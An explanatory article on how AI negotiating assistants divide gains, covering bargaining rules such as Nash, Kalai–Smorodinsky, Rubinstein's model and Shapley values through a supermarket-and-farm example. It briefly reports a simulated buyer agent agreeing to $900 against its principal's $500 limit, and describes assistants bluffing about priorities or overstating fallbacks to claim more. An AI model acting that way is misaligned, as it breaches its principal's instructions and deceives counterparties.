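# How AI assistants can divide a negotiated gain without leaving smaller parties worse off

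## What it means to divide a gain without a loser

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers on behalf of people or organisations. Computer scientists have studied it for more than thirty years. Rosenschein and Zlotkin published an early classification of negotiation problems in 1994 (*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, 2026), and a competition later set hand-coded bargaining strategies against one another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can haggle in ordinary language, and consumers have begun using them to do so. SlashGear's *Car Buyers Are Turning To ChatGPT* describes an add-on for both chatbots that finds a car, puts down a refundable $500 deposit and bargains with the dealer over the price.

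An assistant is an AI agent that negotiates or acts for a particular person or organisation, called its principal. A columnist gives an everyday example in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* Meta's Muse, acting as assistant with the columnist as its principal, found a cheaper plan at the columnist's current internet provider. It then offered to phone the provider and ask for the retention team, the staff who try to keep customers from leaving. If the provider answers with its own AI agent, two assistants negotiate the bill.

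Suppose the customer could get the same service from a rival for $50 a month, and serving this customer costs the provider $30 a month. A party's fallback is what it gets without an agreement. The customer's fallback is the rival's plan at $50, and the provider's is no revenue and no cost. A party's gain is what an agreement gives it above its fallback. At a price of $42, the customer gains $8 a month and the provider gains $12. At $35, the customer gains $15 and the provider gains $5. The joint gain is the sum of the two, which is $20 a month at both prices.

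People easily confuse the fallback with the current situation. If the customer pays $60 a month today, a new price of $42 is an $18 loss for the provider only if the customer would otherwise have kept paying $60. If the customer would have left, the provider is $12 a month better off with the deal. Much of a negotiation is therefore an argument about fallbacks, in which each side wants the other to believe that it can easily walk away.

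Economists have a standard notation for all this. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out in 1950 the case of two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates it with a set S of feasible outcomes and a point s. Each outcome in S is a pair (x₁, x₂) that records how much each party values it, while s = (s₁, s₂) records what each gets without an agreement. Theorists call s the disagreement point. In these terms:

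- Party i's gain is xᵢ − sᵢ.
- An outcome meets the condition of individual rationality if x₁ ≥ s₁ and x₂ ≥ s₂, so that no party ends below its fallback.
- A move from outcome x to outcome y is a Pareto improvement if y₁ ≥ x₁ and y₂ ≥ x₂, with at least one of the two strictly greater. Someone is better off and no one is worse off.

The values are utilities, numbers that represent one party's preferences on that party's own scale. Adding two parties' utilities makes sense only where both measure the same thing, such as dollars. The joint gain is a sound measure in the internet case because the values share a unit, but it is less reliable where the parties care about things without a price.

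A Pareto improvement is a demanding standard because even one loser rules it out. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment in which Dubé and Misra compared personalised prices with the best single price for everyone. They estimated that personalised pricing would lower the price for more than 60% of consumers and raise the firm's expected profit by 19%. Consumers' total surplus, their combined gain over not buying, would fall by 23%. Although the firm and most of its customers would benefit, the change wouldn't be a Pareto improvement, because some customers would pay more.

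### Two issues and a better bargain

When parties negotiate only a price, the negotiation is zero-sum once a deal is certain, because each dollar off the bill is a dollar less revenue for the provider. When they negotiate several issues, it is usually not zero-sum, since they rarely care about the issues in the same proportions.

Suppose a supermarket chain (the large party) and a farm that supplies it (the small party) are negotiating the delivery schedule (issue A) and the payment date (issue B). Getting its way on A is worth 60 points to the chain and 10 to the farm. Getting its way on B is worth 40 points to the chain and 20 to the farm. A party that gets half of what it wants on an issue gets half the points, and both get 0 if they don't reach a deal.

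Two assistants might by default split each issue evenly. The chain then gets 30 + 20 = 50 and the farm gets 5 + 10 = 15, written (50, 15). If the chain instead gets its way on A and the farm on B, the result is (60, 20). Both do better, even though the issues are the same.

| Settlement | Large party | Small party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each issue split evenly | 50 | 15 |
| A to the small party, B to the large | 40 | 10 |
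| A to the large party, B to the small | 60 | 20 |
| A and a quarter of B to the large party, the rest of B to the small | 70 | 15 |
| Both issues to the large party | 100 | 0 |
| Both issues to the small party | 0 | 30 |

The improvement comes from a difference in priorities. The chain values A over B in the ratio 3 to 2, while the farm values B twice as much as A. If A had been worth 18 to the farm and B 12, its priorities would have matched the chain's, and no swap could have made both better off than the even split did, because the farm would have lost 3 points for every 10 the chain gained.

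Teachers of negotiation call the search for such swaps integrative bargaining. *Expanding the Pie*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends that negotiators explore the interests behind each side's demands, share information selectively and look for trade-offs. It describes this as a shift from claiming value to creating it.

### Where the joint gain runs out

At (60, 20) no such swap is left. The chain can still win a share of B, but the farm loses 1 point for every 2 the chain gains. The farm can still win a share of A, but the chain loses 6 points for every point the farm gains. From here, the parties can only divide the gain they have already created.

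Neither individual rationality nor Pareto improvement settles that division. Even (100, 0) meets individual rationality, since the farm gets exactly its fallback. It also has no Pareto improvement, because giving the farm more would leave the chain with less. Some rule or contest must therefore determine the division. Theorists use the term "bargaining solution" for a rule that picks one feasible division given the parties' fallbacks, and they have proposed several that produce different divisions.

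Money can make further joint gains possible. Suppose the points were thousands of dollars and the chain could make a side payment, a transfer that adjusts the division. The chain could then take both issues and pay the farm 30, which gives (70, 30) and leaves both better off than (60, 20). But any payment between 20 and 40 would also leave both better off, and within that range the chain wants to pay less while the farm wants to receive more.

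Creating a gain and dividing it are also hard to separate during the talks. *The Inherent Tension Between Value Creation and Value Claiming During Bargaining Interactions* (Craver, 2010) covers both the techniques that uncover joint gains and the tactics proficient negotiators then use to claim a greater share. The same information serves both purposes. To find the swap, someone has to learn that the farm cares mostly about the payment date. Once the chain's assistant knows this, it can offer the straight swap, or it can pretend that B matters a great deal to the chain and concede only three quarters of it. Pretending leads to (70, 15). The chain is then 20 points better off than under the even split, while the farm gains nothing, even though its candour made the improvement possible. If the farm's assistant had kept quiet, both might have stayed at (50, 15).

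Assistants that agree on a fair rule can still fail to agree on a price if they disagree about the facts. Xie models sellers and buyers who delegate to agents with different evidence about what a good is worth to the buyer, and shows that two agents can fail to trade even when both use the same equal-split rule. Suppose the good costs the seller $20. If the seller's agent estimates that the good is worth $100 to the buyer, it asks for $60, halfway between the two. If the buyer's agent estimates that it is worth $60, it offers $40. Both agents follow the rule and both estimates imply a gain to share, but there is no deal if neither agent moves. Xie's result is theoretical, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

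### Three ways a smaller party can lose

A party can be the smaller one because it has a worse fallback, fewer resources or a less capable assistant. These don't always go together, since a large company may use a cheap, less capable model while a household with little money uses a very good one. Any smaller party can lose in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

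A party can end below its fallback. In the two-issue example, suppose the farm had another customer whose offer was worth 18 points. The even split, at 15, would then leave the farm 3 points worse off than if it had walked away, while the swap would leave it 2 points ahead. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an account of simulated sales between AI agents, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer, the deal fell $400 below the fallback of not buying. If the $500 was only a hope and the buyer valued the phone at its usual price of $1,000, the buyer still came out $100 ahead, although the agent had breached its instructions.

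In theory, a principal can prevent this loss by forbidding any deal worse than the fallback. The buyers in Xie's model set limits of this kind on their agents, such as a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus, and a machine enforces them. A cap protects a principal who knows what the alternative is worth, while the protection from a minimum surplus depends on how accurately the agent estimates the principal's values.

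A smaller party can also end up above its fallback but with less than it would have got from an assistant as capable as the other side's. This happens to the farm if it ends at (70, 15) when a better assistant would have secured (60, 20). Stanford HAI reports that in simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, and weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of profit. Those figures come from models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the effect may differ in size with current models. It has also appeared in sales of real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace for the company's employees, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

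The buyer kept the missing $27. A loss like this can leave the joint gain unchanged, and a spending cap or minimum price won't catch it if the deal stays within the limit. The principal can't detect it either without knowing what another assistant would have achieved. The standard is narrow, however, because it isolates the assistant's skill. A party with a poor fallback may do badly even when both assistants are equally good.

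Finally, an agreement can harm someone who is not party to it. If the chain's preferred schedule sends lorries past a row of houses at night, the residents are worse off, and neither the 60 nor the 20 includes their loss. The swap is a Pareto improvement for the two parties who made it, but not for everyone it affects. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a fully booked clinic that urgent patients contact through AI agents. An urgent patient can get a slot only if a patient with a routine appointment loses one, so the researchers count a success only when the clinic also rebooks the displaced patient. Displacing someone may well be right when another patient's need is urgent, but a score based only on the urgent patient's outcome would leave out the displaced patient's loss.

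In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about whole economies. They forecast that AI agents will trade in markets closely connected to the human economy, and they warn of systemic risks and wider inequality. The position of outsiders also becomes harder to ignore as the number of parties grows, because some parties can form a coalition, a group that acts together and shares what it obtains, and leave the rest out.

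### What each kind of evidence can settle

Bargaining theory shows which divisions meet which conditions, given the parties' values and fallbacks. For example, it can prove that (60, 20) is better for both parties than (50, 15). *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* treats the theory as the "ground truth" for judging what agents negotiate. However, the theory cannot predict whether a particular assistant will find the swap or give most of the gain away.

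In a simulation, researchers choose the values and fallbacks, so they can count every deal that leaves someone worse off than their fallback. They can also rerun the same negotiation with a different model on one side, which makes simulation well suited to measuring how much a principal loses by using a weaker assistant. *The Automated but Risky Game*, the study behind Stanford HAI's figures, compares agents in this way. The weakness is that the buyers and sellers are imaginary, and an assistant may receive a complete statement of preferences that no real person would write down.

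Experiments with people include that last step. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange among employees, assistants chatted with their principals for about five minutes and then ranked pairs of books as the principals did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant can therefore bargain well and still get something its principal doesn't want. The participants worked for an AI company and were giving away a book, so researchers can learn little from them about people who badly need a deal.

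After the assistants agree, law and commercial practice affect whether the buyer of the $900 phone can get out of the purchase, who pays if not, and whether the farm can make the chain keep its side of the swap. Real contracts have actual stakes, but they seldom record what either party would have done without them, so an observer who knows the price may still not know how the parties divided the gain.

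## Theory: rules for dividing a gain between two parties

The outcomes that leave no further Pareto improvement for the supermarket chain and the farm form a frontier, which runs from (0, 30) through (60, 20) to (100, 0), with the chain's points listed first. To justify choosing one of these outcomes, economists propose axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have in every negotiation, and then work out which rule has all of them.

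Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two ways to read a rule for dividing a gain. Nash offered his rule as a description of what two rational bargainers would agree on. Others treat it as a prescription, like an arbitrator's recommendation. Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences, and a cheap assistant facing an expensive one doesn't fit that assumption. As a prescription, the rule doesn't depend on skill, because two assistants could agree to compute the answer and accept it. But assistants that follow different rules would still disagree.

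### The product of the gains

Nash's rule picks the feasible outcome with the greatest product of gains, (x₁ − s₁)(x₂ − s₂). The product is 1,200 at (60, 20), compared with 750 at the even split (50, 15) and 1,050 at (70, 15). The rule in effect compares percentage changes in the two gains. If the farm gave up 1 point from (60, 20), the chain could gain 2, but that would cut the farm's gain by 5% and raise the chain's by only 3.3%. Raising the farm's gain by 5% would cut the chain's by 10%.

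Four axioms lead to this rule:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry:** if the negotiation would look the same with the parties swapped, both get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** the agreement stays the same if someone rescales one party's utilities, by multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant.
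- **Contraction independence:** if some outcomes that the parties did not choose turn out to be unavailable, the parties keep the agreement they had.

Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies all four, and the farm's case shows how the proof works. It starts with an imaginary, larger negotiation whose frontier is a straight line from (0, 40) to (120, 0). That line touches the real frontier at (60, 20) and lies above it everywhere else. If we multiply the farm's points by 3, the line runs from (0, 120) to (120, 0) and is symmetric between the two parties. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require (60, 60), which by scale invariance corresponds to (60, 20) in the original points. If we now remove the imaginary outcomes that the chain and the farm can't reach, (60, 20) is still available, so contraction independence requires them to keep it.

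Theorists dispute this last step. Removing the imaginary outcomes cut the chain's best possible result from 120 to 100 and the farm's from 40 to 30. The farm's best result fell by a larger proportion, but Nash's rule does not adjust for this.

### Equal fractions, equal gains and the largest sum

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule by giving up contraction independence. Each party gets the same fraction of its best possible gain, and that fraction is as large as possible:

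(x₁ − s₁)/(a₁ − s₁) = (x₂ − s₂)/(a₂ − s₂)

Here aᵢ is the most party i could get without pushing the other below its fallback. This maximum is 100 for the chain and 30 for the farm. The rule gives the chain 62.5 and the farm 18.75, which is 62.5% of each party's maximum.

The farm does slightly worse here than under Nash's rule. But Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with an axiom called monotonicity, which can protect a smaller party. If new possibilities let the farm get more at every level of the chain's payoff, while the chain's best possible result stays the same, monotonicity requires that the farm not end up with less.

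Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the farm buys a cold store, so it can accept the chain's schedule and payment date at little cost. The outcome (100, 18) becomes feasible, and the frontier is now a straight line from (0, 30) to (100, 18). Nash's rule picks (100, 18), where the product is 1,800. The farm drops from 20 to 18 because it became more flexible, even before it pays for the cold store. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks about (71.4, 21.4), which raises the farm from 18.75 to about 21.4. A small supplier that expects its partner's assistant to apply Nash's rule would therefore have a reason to hide its flexibility, or not to invest in it.

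The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain, x₁ − s₁ = x₂ − s₂, and makes that gain as large as possible. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, credits the rule to work that Ehud Kalai published in 1977. It satisfies symmetry, contraction independence and a strong form of monotonicity, under which neither party loses when the possibilities grow and the fallbacks stay the same. It is not scale invariant, and on a frontier with a flat stretch it can miss an outcome that is better for one party and no worse for the other. In the two-issue case it picks about (25.7, 25.7). The farm gets the payment date it wants and four sevenths of what it wants on the delivery schedule. Compared with Nash's rule, the chain gets 34.3 points less and the farm gets 5.7 more.

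The last rule maximises the sum, x₁ + x₂. Rachmilevitch traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and restricts the rule to outcomes that meet individual rationality. Like the egalitarian rule, it is not scale invariant. The sum is 80 at (60, 20) and 100 at (100, 0), so the chain gets both issues and the farm ends at its fallback. Without the restriction, the farm could end below its fallback. If it had another customer's offer worth 18 points, (100, 0) would still have the largest sum.

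| Rule | What it does | Points only | 100 to share freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | (60, 20) | (50, 50) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalises fractions of the best possible gain | (62.5, 18.75) | (50, 50) |
| Egalitarian | Equalises gains | (25.7, 25.7) | (50, 50) |
| Sum | Maximises the total | (100, 0) | Any division of 100 |

The last column shows the case with side payments, in which the chain takes both issues and pays the farm 50. Nash showed that his rule gives each party the same money profit whenever both value money in direct proportion to its amount. The sum rule requires the parties to create the full 100 but does not specify how to divide it.

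His own example shows how the rule works without money. Bill and Jack barter small goods, and under the solution, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. This side payment in kind lowers their total gain from 18 to 17 but raises Jack's gain from 4 to 5.

Under Nash's rule, side payments more than double what the farm gets but reduce what the chain gets from 60 points to 50. A chain that expected this rule to apply would therefore prefer not to allow side payments, even though they increase the joint gain. Under the egalitarian rule, the chain would welcome them, because it would get 50 points instead of 25.7.

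### Comparing one party's points with another's

The egalitarian and sum rules make sense only if a point means the same to both parties. Otherwise, as Rachmilevitch puts the objection, they add apples to oranges, and the choice of units can change the outcome. If the farm's points are multiplied by 3, its preferences stay the same, but both rules now pick (60, 20) in the original points, instead of (25.7, 25.7) for the egalitarian rule and (100, 0) for the sum rule. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes don't change. An assistant that reports its principal's preferences could exploit this by exaggerating all its principal's gains under the sum rule and understating them under the egalitarian rule.

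The Nash, egalitarian and sum rules now all give (60, 20). For any two-party problem, there is a scale on which these three rules agree, a result that Rachmilevitch credits to John Harsanyi. Critics of Nash's rule can use this result to challenge a standard textbook view that the rule involves no comparison between people. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions that view. In the farm's case, Nash's rule in effect treats one farm point as worth three chain points. That exchange rate comes from the shape of the frontier and takes no account of either party's need.

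The apples-and-oranges objection has good replies. Parties dividing money already have a common unit. Rachmilevitch adds that even without money, we can suppose that each negotiation is already expressed in units that allow a fair comparison between the two parties. Scale invariance then becomes a principle of justice, which stops a party from taking a larger share just because its partner cares less intensely. He also combines the competing ideas into a guarantee: each party should get at least the smallest amount it would receive under equal gains, equal sacrifices or the largest sum. He proves that, for two parties, a continuous and scale-invariant rule meets this guarantee exactly when it always gives each party at least the lower of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky amounts, which is 18.75 for the farm.

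However, comparing utilities doesn't always help the smaller party. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side. The partner could buy ingredients far more cheaply, which would save $5 million, and it asked for 80% of the saving. It argued that this split would give both sides about the same utility, because $1 million would be life-changing for the small side while $4 million hardly mattered to a company of its size. Nalebuff's side answered that a partner who cared so little about money could easily give up 80% of the saving.

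The partner was appealing to equal gains, while Nalebuff was appealing to equal sacrifices, where each side gives up the same amount from its ideal outcome. Nalebuff sees no theoretical reason to prefer either principle. In the experiments he cites, people who divided tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices in one study and to equal gains in another. Equal sacrifices also do not always favour the smaller side. If the chain and the farm each gave up 20 points from their ideals of 100 and 30, the chain would get 80 and the farm 10.

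Risk creates a similar problem for Nash's rule. Because of scale invariance, multiplying a party's utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the division, but a party's greater fear of a bad result does. Kıbrıs works through a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country that wants a higher tariff. When both are risk-neutral, Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway along the range. When the candidate is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to a third of the range. If the parties were sharing $100, the cautious one would get $33 under Nash's rule, about $38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and $50 under an equal split of the dollars.

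A household too poor to risk a failed deal is likely to be the cautious party, so its poverty reduces its share, as it did in the argument of Nalebuff's partner. When the gain is money, a smaller party has good reason to ask for equal dollar gains and to resist calculations based on how much each side needs or enjoys the money.

### Fallbacks and threats

Even when both parties gain the same amount in dollars, their final shares depend on their fallbacks. Suppose the parties can divide $100 however they like, and their fallbacks are $40 for the large party and $0 for the small one. The joint gain is $60. Nash's rule then gives each party its fallback plus half the joint gain, so the large party gets $70 and the small one gets $30. Both gain $30, but the large party still ends with more than twice as much because it would have had $40 without a deal.

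For the same reason, a smaller party may gain more from a better alternative than from a better rule. In the example with two issues and no side payments, if another customer offers the farm a deal worth 18 points, the outcome under Nash's rule moves from (60, 20) to (36, 24). The farm now gets its way on the payment date and on 40% of the schedule. It doesn't have to take the other offer, but the chain has to believe that the offer exists. When the parties are dividing money, an assistant gains its principal 50 cents for every dollar by which it convincingly overstates the principal's fallback.

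A party can also gain by worsening the other's fallback. With 100 to share, Nash's rule gives the large party 50 + (s₁ − s₂)/2, so it gains as much from lowering the small party's fallback as from raising its own by the same amount. If both fallbacks are 40, each party gets 50. The chain then threatens to spread damaging stories about the farm if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would cut the farm's fallback to 0 and cost the chain 10. With fallbacks of 30 and 0, the chain gets 65 and the farm gets 35, so the chain gains 15 without carrying out the threat. A threat increases a party's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the party making it.

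The farm's 35 is above its threatened fallback of 0, so the deal meets individual rationality. But the farm would have had 40 if the chain had left it alone. If gains are measured from a threatened fallback, a deal can therefore count as having no losers even when the smaller party would have been better off had the two never met.

Nash excluded threats in 1950 by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to "situations in which threats can play a role". The argument for counting threats is that a party with a credible threat will reject a rule that ignores it. This is a strong argument if the aim is to predict what hard bargainers will do. But using a rule that counts threats to decide how a gain should be divided rewards parties for acquiring the means to harm each other.

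The axioms can't distinguish an honest advantage from a threat. As Kıbrıs points out, the theory treats two negotiations as identical if they have the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point. Whoever chooses the fallbacks that go into the formula therefore has to make the distinction. One defensible choice is to set each party's fallback at what it would have if the other left it alone. Refusing to buy from the farm would then count as a legitimate fallback, but spreading stories about it would not. Some cases will be borderline, such as a chain threatening to stop buying the farm's other crops.

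### Patience as bargaining power

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed the haggling itself, which none of these rules describes. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1 until one accepts the other's proposal.

Delay is costly. In the best-known version, a player values a share received one round later at only δ times the same share now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. A patient player has a δ close to 1. Let x be the share that player 1 asks for when proposing, and y the share that player 2 offers player 1 when the roles are reversed. Neither offers more than it takes to make the other accept:

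- Player 2 offers what player 1 would get by waiting a round, so y = δ₁x.
- Player 1 leaves player 2 what it would get by waiting a round, so 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y).

Together these give x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Both players can work this out in advance, so they agree in the first round.

If both parties have a δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% and the other gets 47.4%. As both become more patient, the division approaches the equal split given by Nash's rule. This is a well-known result in the "Nash program", an effort to connect rules derived from axioms with the moves bargainers make. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, traces the program to Nash's 1953 paper and argues that it still has important directions to explore.

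Unequal patience has a large effect on the split. If the chain has a δ of 0.99 and the farm, which needs cash to pay its pickers, has a δ of 0.95, the chain gets 84% of the gain when it makes the first offer and 83% when the farm does. This is true even if the farm's assistant is just as capable and its fallback just as good, because each week of delay hurts the farm about five times as much.

Software that exchanges offers in seconds would not remove this advantage. Shorter rounds reduce what both parties lose from each delay in the same proportion, so the benefit of going first disappears while the patient party's advantage remains. As the time between offers approaches zero, the chain still gets about 84%. The farm would do better with a loan that let it wait, or with an assistant that didn't mention the payroll. The model assumes that each party knows how patient the other is, and an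 assistant that mentions a Friday deadline reveals this.

Theorists can account for patience in Nash's rule by weighting it. Kıbrıs describes a version that drops symmetry and maximises (x₁ − s₁)^p (x₂ − s₂)^(1 − p), where p is the first party's bargaining power. In the two-issue case, the rule still picks (60, 20) for any p from one third to 0.6. At 0.7 it picks (70, 15), the same split the parties reached when the chain's assistant bluffed about the payment date. At 0.84 the farm gets 8 points, compared with 15 if the parties had split each issue evenly. The weights can describe such results but don't justify them, because some weight fits any point on the frontier that gives both parties a gain.

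The prediction also depends on the details of the procedure. In another version of his model, Rubinstein charged each player a fixed cost per round. If the first proposer's cost is lower, it gets the whole pie, no matter how small the difference. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during the talks depend on a separate game between them. The model can then have several equilibria, so it no longer predicts a single division. Their setting is closer to a chain and a farm that keep trading under an old contract while they negotiate a new one.

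In a model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, being tough wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to fail. Whoever has the larger share loses more if they fail and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards an even split. Patience is a source of power in some procedures and much less important in others, so it matters to a smaller party which procedure the assistants use.

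### What hidden values cost

So far both assistants have known what every outcome was worth to each side. If they have to ask, a party can gain by lying even when both assistants apply Nash's rule correctly. Suppose the chain swaps its two values and reports 40 for the schedule and 60 for the payment date. The rule then gives the chain the schedule and a sixth of the payment date. By the parties' true values, the chain gets about 66.7 points and the farm about 16.7, so the lie gains the chain 6.7 points and loses the farm 3.3.

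Could a cleverer procedure make honesty pay and still find every worthwhile deal? Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general it can't. They considered a seller with one object and a single buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance whether a trade would be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following without outside money:

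- make honest reporting each party's best strategy when the other is honest;
- give each party, whatever its own value, an expected gain of at least zero;
- produce a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Real haggling doesn't require honesty, as the first condition does, but the result still covers every form of haggling in which the players respond optimally to each other, including haggling between very capable assistants. For any bargaining game, a mediator could ask each player for its true value and then play the strategy that player would have used. If a player could do better by lying to the mediator, its original strategy would not have been the best one.

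Suppose the buyer pays only the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's full reported value. Neither can improve its own price by lying. However, each receives the entire joint gain, so this scheme pays the gain out twice and an outsider has to cover the difference. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected joint gain from all worthwhile trades is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy that would make all those trades happen is also 1/6.

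Without a subsidy, the parties have to miss some deals. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a double auction in which buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no deal. When the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each spread evenly between $0 and $100, in one equilibrium a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + $25 and a buyer with value v bids ⅔v + $8.33. Each shifts its price in its own favor because that price moves the midpoint.

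A seller whose cost is $30 asks for $45. A buyer who values the object at $60 bids $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. A buyer who values it at $50 bids only $41.67, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of $20. In general, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, or 1/4 on the scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the average gain per meeting is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The auction completes only 56% of the worthwhile trades, but the trades it misses are the ones with the smallest gains.

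For this case, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure does better on average without a subsidy. Better assistants could not recover the other 16% if each pursued its own principal's interest and could not independently check the other's claims. Evidence about the values that the other side can verify, such as a cost record, would change the problem.

The result also depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither party has a reason to lie. Most negotiations also involve more than one object. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the setting to two assets, where describing each party's private information already takes three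 numbers.

A procedure can avoid the missed deals by giving up the guarantee to each party. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that finds every worthwhile trade without outside money, but a party that already knows its own value may expect to do worse under it than by staying out. A farm that signed up in advance could end up below its fallback on the day.

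A fixed price may be the better compromise for a smaller party. If an outsider sets the price and each side can only accept or refuse, neither has to accept a loss and a skilled assistant can't gain by bluffing. McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example with values between $0 and $100, a price of $50 captures 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% for the double auction. A party with a weak assistant might well accept that smaller total, provided the stronger side doesn't choose the price.

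## Theory: agreements among three or more parties

When two parties negotiate, each can block any deal by walking away. With three, two can make a deal without the third and leave it with nothing. A rule based only on each party's own fallback doesn't account for this risk, because it leaves out what pairs could obtain together.

Suppose the assistants of a hotel (A) and two cafés (B and C) are negotiating a joint order of cooking oil. None of them gets a discount alone. The hotel and either café would save $60 a month together, the two cafés would save $20, and all three would save $100. They can divide the savings by paying one another. Nash's rule, extended to three parties, maximises the product of the three gains and gives each party $33.33. It would give the same split even if the hotel and café B could save $90 without C. Those two would then get $66.67 between them under the rule,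 but they could get $90 by dropping C, so they probably would.

### What each group could obtain

Cooperative game theory, the branch that deals with coalitions, therefore starts from a list of what every possible group could obtain by itself. The list is the characteristic function, written v(S) for a coalition S, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. For the buying group:

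- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = v(AC) = 60
- v(BC) = 20
- v(ABC) = 100

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He sets two conditions for using a single number. The members must share a unit of value, such as money, that they can pass to one another. The worst threats against the coalition must also cost little to carry out, or v(S) will be too pessimistic. For example, if the hotel could wipe out the cafés' $20 by buying up the local oil at a loss of $500, v(BC) would strictly be 0, even though the hotel would hardly ever do this.

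A division is in the core if it pays out all of v(ABC) and gives every coalition at least what it could obtain on its own. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and its game-theoretic form to Donald Gillies in 1959. The core extends individual rationality from single parties to groups. In the buying group, the hotel and café B must get at least 60 together, which leaves at most 40 for C. By the same reasoning, B can get at most 40 and the hotel at most 80. Each party's limit is the amount it adds to what the other two could obtain without it.

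That leaves many divisions in the core. With the hotel's amount listed first, they include (20, 40, 40), (80, 10, 10) and even (80, 20, 0). In the last, café C joins the order and gets nothing, but neither C alone nor any pair that includes C can do better. Being in the core means only that no group has a reason to leave, which is a weaker guarantee than a small member might expect.

### Two ways to pick one division

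Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that gives a single division of the gain. If the parties join one at a time, each adds some amount to what those already there could gain together. A party's share, called its Shapley value, is the average of the amounts it adds over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | Hotel A | Café B | Café C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
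| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

For n parties, the formula for party i adds up, over every coalition S that includes i,

(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where |S| is the number of members and the fraction is the share of orders in which i arrives to complete exactly that coalition. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms at once. The rule pays out the whole joint gain, treats parties equally if they contribute equally, and pays nothing to a party that adds nothing to any coalition. The fourth axiom, additivity, requires that dividing two games separately and adding the results give the same answer as dividing them together. Serrano considers this one mainly a mathematical convenience. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that it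 can go, along with the axiom about parties that add nothing, if the rule instead pays a party the same in any two games where it contributes the same.

*The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced the nucleolus. Under any proposed division, the surplus of a coalition S is the amount its members receive minus v(S). The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

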